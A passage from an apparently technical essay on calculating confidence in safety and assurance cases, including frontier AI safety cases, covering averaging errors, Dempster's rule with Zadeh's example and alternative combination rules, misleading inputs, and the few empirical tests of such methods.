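Bloomfield and Rushby give a weaker answer to the problem of counting hazards. They consider two subclaims with confidences of 95 and 50 percent, which average 72.5 percent. If the first is split into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95 percent, the average rises to 90.9 percent. They call the example contrived because confidence in each part would fall if, for instance, developers divided one test campaign into ten. But if the original subclaim was that ten hazards are all under control, each part must be at least as probable as the whole. If the hazards are independent, each part would be at about 99.5 percent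 and the average would rise to 95 percent. It would be better to divide the original subclaim's weight among the ten parts, which keeps the average at 72.5 percent when each part is at 95 percent.

The critique did apply to the earlier version of Assurance 2.0. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* chose that version in February 2025 partly because it was presented as addressing concerns such as Graydon and Holloway's. That version's main rule for calculating confidence was the product, which Bloomfield and Rushby dropped as the default partly because of results like the one for the twenty hazards.

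No defender of the Dempster-Shafer methods appears to have published a point-by-point reply. The group in Toulouse has instead refined its method, first in *Safety Case Confidence Propagation Based on Dempster-Shafer theory* and then in the work of Idmessaoud and colleagues, who have also changed how they collect experts' judgements. If their logical expression for a step makes the top claim depend on every hazard being under control, one hazard with a support of 0.05 limits the top claim's support to 0.05, which removes the averaging error. *A qualitative counterpart of belief functions with application to uncertainty propagation* largely agrees with the critics about the quality of the inputs. It describes the numbers as often "a naive encoding of qualitative expert inputs" and proposes a version without them.

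### Dempster's rule and Zadeh's example

Bloomfield and Rushby also object that critics have called Dempster's rule into question and that the many alternatives show the matter is unsettled. For two sources with masses m₁ and m₂, the rule gives each set of answers X the mass:

m(X) = [sum of m₁(Y) × m₂(Z) over all Y and Z whose shared answers are exactly X] / (1 − K)

K is the total of the products for which Y and Z share no answer, so it measures the conflict between the sources.

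The best-known objection comes from Lotfi Zadeh, who used the example of two doctors with different diagnoses. In a safety version, a car has failed to brake, and two assessors consider a camera fault (A), a brake fault (B) and a software fault (C). The first assessor gives 0.99 to A, the second gives 0.99 to B, and both give 0.01 to C.

| | Second assessor: B (0.99) | Second assessor: C (0.01) |
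|---|---|---|
| First assessor: A (0.99) | Contradiction: 0.9801 | Contradiction: 0.0099 |
| First assessor: C (0.01) | Contradiction: 0.0099 | C: 0.0001 |

K is 0.9999. The rule discards it and divides the remaining 0.0001 by 0.0001, which gives C a belief of 1. The combined result therefore treats a software fault as certain, although both assessors thought it very unlikely. C would also get a belief of 1 if each assessor had given it 0.5 or one in a billion.

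The same thing can happen with hardly any conflict. Suppose both assessors give 0.99 to A, and one gives the remaining 0.01 to B while the other gives it to C. The combined belief in A is then 1, although neither assessor was certain. The discarded mass K is only about 0.02, so recording it would not warn anyone.

### Three replies to Zadeh

Smets keeps the conflict visible by leaving the 0.9999 in place and labelling it as contradiction. *General combination rules for qualitative and quantitative beliefs* (2009) objects that this only postpones the problem, because Smets's betting probabilities require the same division, which again gives C a value of 1. Other rules move the conflict elsewhere. *Adaptative combination rule and proportional conflict redistribution rule for information fusion* compares several of them on a version of the example with 0.9 and 0.1. The middle rows below show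 the results of two of these rules with Zadeh's figures.

| Method | Support for C | Non-defeat of C | What happens to the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dempster's rule | 1 | 1 | Discarded |
| Yager's rule | 0.0001 | 1 | Goes to "A, B or C" |
| Dubois and Prade's rule | 0.0001 | 0.020 | Goes mostly to "A or B" |
| Dempster's rule, each assessor 99% reliable | 0.015 | 0.020 | Discarded |

Dubois and Prade's rule seems the most useful to an investigator. It gives "A or B" a support of 0.98, so the engineers would inspect the camera and the brakes first. It assumes that at least one assessor is right, whereas Yager's rule treats the disagreement as providing no information.

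Another reply is to discount the sources before combining them, as in the last row. *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources* (Haenni and Hartmann, 2005) proposes a general model of this kind. A 1% chance that each assessor is unreliable lowers the support for C from 1 to 0.015, with A and B at 0.49 each. C gets more than half of the belief only if that chance is below about one in 20,000, and few people deserve that much trust. *Infinite classes of counter-examples to the Dempster's rule of combination* argues that discounting can help but doesn't fix the rule, because two equally reliable sources can still conflict heavily.

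According to *Zadeh Example*, Haenni's own reply, in 2005, was that the surprising result comes from how Zadeh modelled the situation. The first assessor gives no mass to B or to any set containing B, which rules out a brake fault completely. The second rules out a camera fault in the same way. If both are right, only C is left. *DSmT* objects that Haenni solves a modified example and leaves the original open. That is true, but the original is about what to conclude from two infallible assessors who almost always disagree, and no safety case has such assessors.

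Most claims in an assurance case are either true or false, so conflicting evidence cannot produce a third answer, but excessive certainty still does harm. Suppose assessors give a support of 1 to the claim that an AI model cannot help attackers, because the model scored low on a cyber test and nobody listed any doubts about the test. A later test, which has a 0.9 probability of being sound, indicates that the model can help them. Dempster's rule discards the 0.9 as conflict and leaves the support at 1. No later evidence could lower it, and if that evidence contradicted the claim with certainty, the rule would give no answer. Assessors should therefore never enter a belief of exactly 1 for a test result.

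### Wrong formulas, unjustified inputs and misread numbers

A formula can be wrong for the claim, as the average was for the 21 hazards. An even clearer example is a network, examined by Graydon and Holloway, that considers how often failures occur and how severe they are, but not which failures are the severe ones. They describe two systems with the same four frequencies and the same four severities. The expected harm is about 1 on their scale in the system whose most frequent failure is the mildest, and about a million in the system whose most frequent failure is the worst. The network gives the same result for both, and would do so even with better data.

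Some calculations mislead because their inputs are unjustified, even though the formula may be fine. One example is the network in which an incomplete hazard list had almost no effect on the result, and Zadeh's example is another if one accepts Haenni's reply. Graydon and Holloway also criticize a questionnaire on whether to trust a hazard log. Its four questions are whether a second person checked the log, whether somebody identified the responsible manager, whether there are attendance records for the workshops, and whether there is information on the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn top marks on all four, because that record counts as information on their competence. No formula can correct this, and a reviewer would have to ask what each answer is evidence of.

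A correct number can still mislead a reader who misunderstands what it measures. The average of 0.765 is a reasonable measure of how well the developers have dealt with a typical hazard, and it misleads only when used as the degree of support for the claim that they have dealt with every hazard. Many proposals make such mistakes more likely because they don't explain how to use the result. Graydon and Holloway point out that a reader who is told that confidence is 80 percent can't know whether that is too little to deploy the system, just enough or more than enough.

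Ayoub and colleagues hint at a test in which uncertainty should not be very high relative to support. After the bad operating history, the opinion about hazard 21 is (0.326, 0.660, 0.014). Support is 23 times the uncertainty, so the claim would pass, even though the evidence against it is twice as strong as the evidence for it. Non-defeat is only 0.34, so a reader who checked it would not accept the claim.

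Each problem needs a different remedy. Bloomfield and Rushby's choice among rules mainly addresses wrong formulas, and their review of the logic can also expose bad inputs. Reporting both support and non-defeat reduces misreading but does not correct a wrong formula. For example, the method for the 21 hazards used a wrong formula even though it reported belief, disbelief and uncertainty.

### Tests of the methods on people and outcomes

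Graydon and Holloway found only two empirical assessments among the twelve proposals. Cyra and Górski had 31 master's students judge simple arguments, five of one type each. When students judged the same conclusion twice, their answers typically differed by 0.6 to 1.0 steps on a verbal scale. Their answers differed from the method's results by 0.7 to 1.1 steps.

So the method agreed with the students nearly as well as the students agreed with themselves. This is encouraging, but the researchers had used the same answers to set the method's parameters, and the students may have been wrong about the arguments. The result is also a reason to be cautious about unaided judgement, which evidently varies from one attempt to the next.

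In the other assessment, by Nair and colleagues, 21 safety experts watched a presentation of a method and said whether the method would make assessments of evidence more accurate. Thirteen agreed, four of them strongly, and eight were neutral. Their answers measure whether experts like the idea, and people often give researchers the answers they seem to want.

No published study appears to have compared calculated confidence in safety cases with later accidents or failures. Diemert's sensitivity tests checked only whether belief moved in the right direction, and the Arcadia group's forecasting test used general questions about world events.

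Graydon and Holloway suggest three lines of research. These would test whether different people who apply a method to the same argument get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system get similar results, and whether systems with higher calculated confidence have fewer accidents. Passing the first test is necessary but proves little alone, since a method that always gave the result "medium" would pass.

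The comparison with accidents would be the most convincing, but accidents are rare and most safety cases are confidential. If 5 percent of top claims with a confidence of 0.95 and 1 percent of those with 0.99 turned out false, researchers would also need roughly 280 cases at each confidence level to detect the difference reliably.

Lower-level claims are easier to check than the top claim. A claim that a detector finds at least 95 percent of cones, or that an AI model cannot complete a certain attack, can be tested again within months using better data or more computing time. If developers recorded values for support and non-defeat before the new test, researchers could count how often claims with a support of 0.9 passed it. That would show whether assessors choose sensible inputs, but not whether the formulas that use those inputs to calculate values for the top claim are right.
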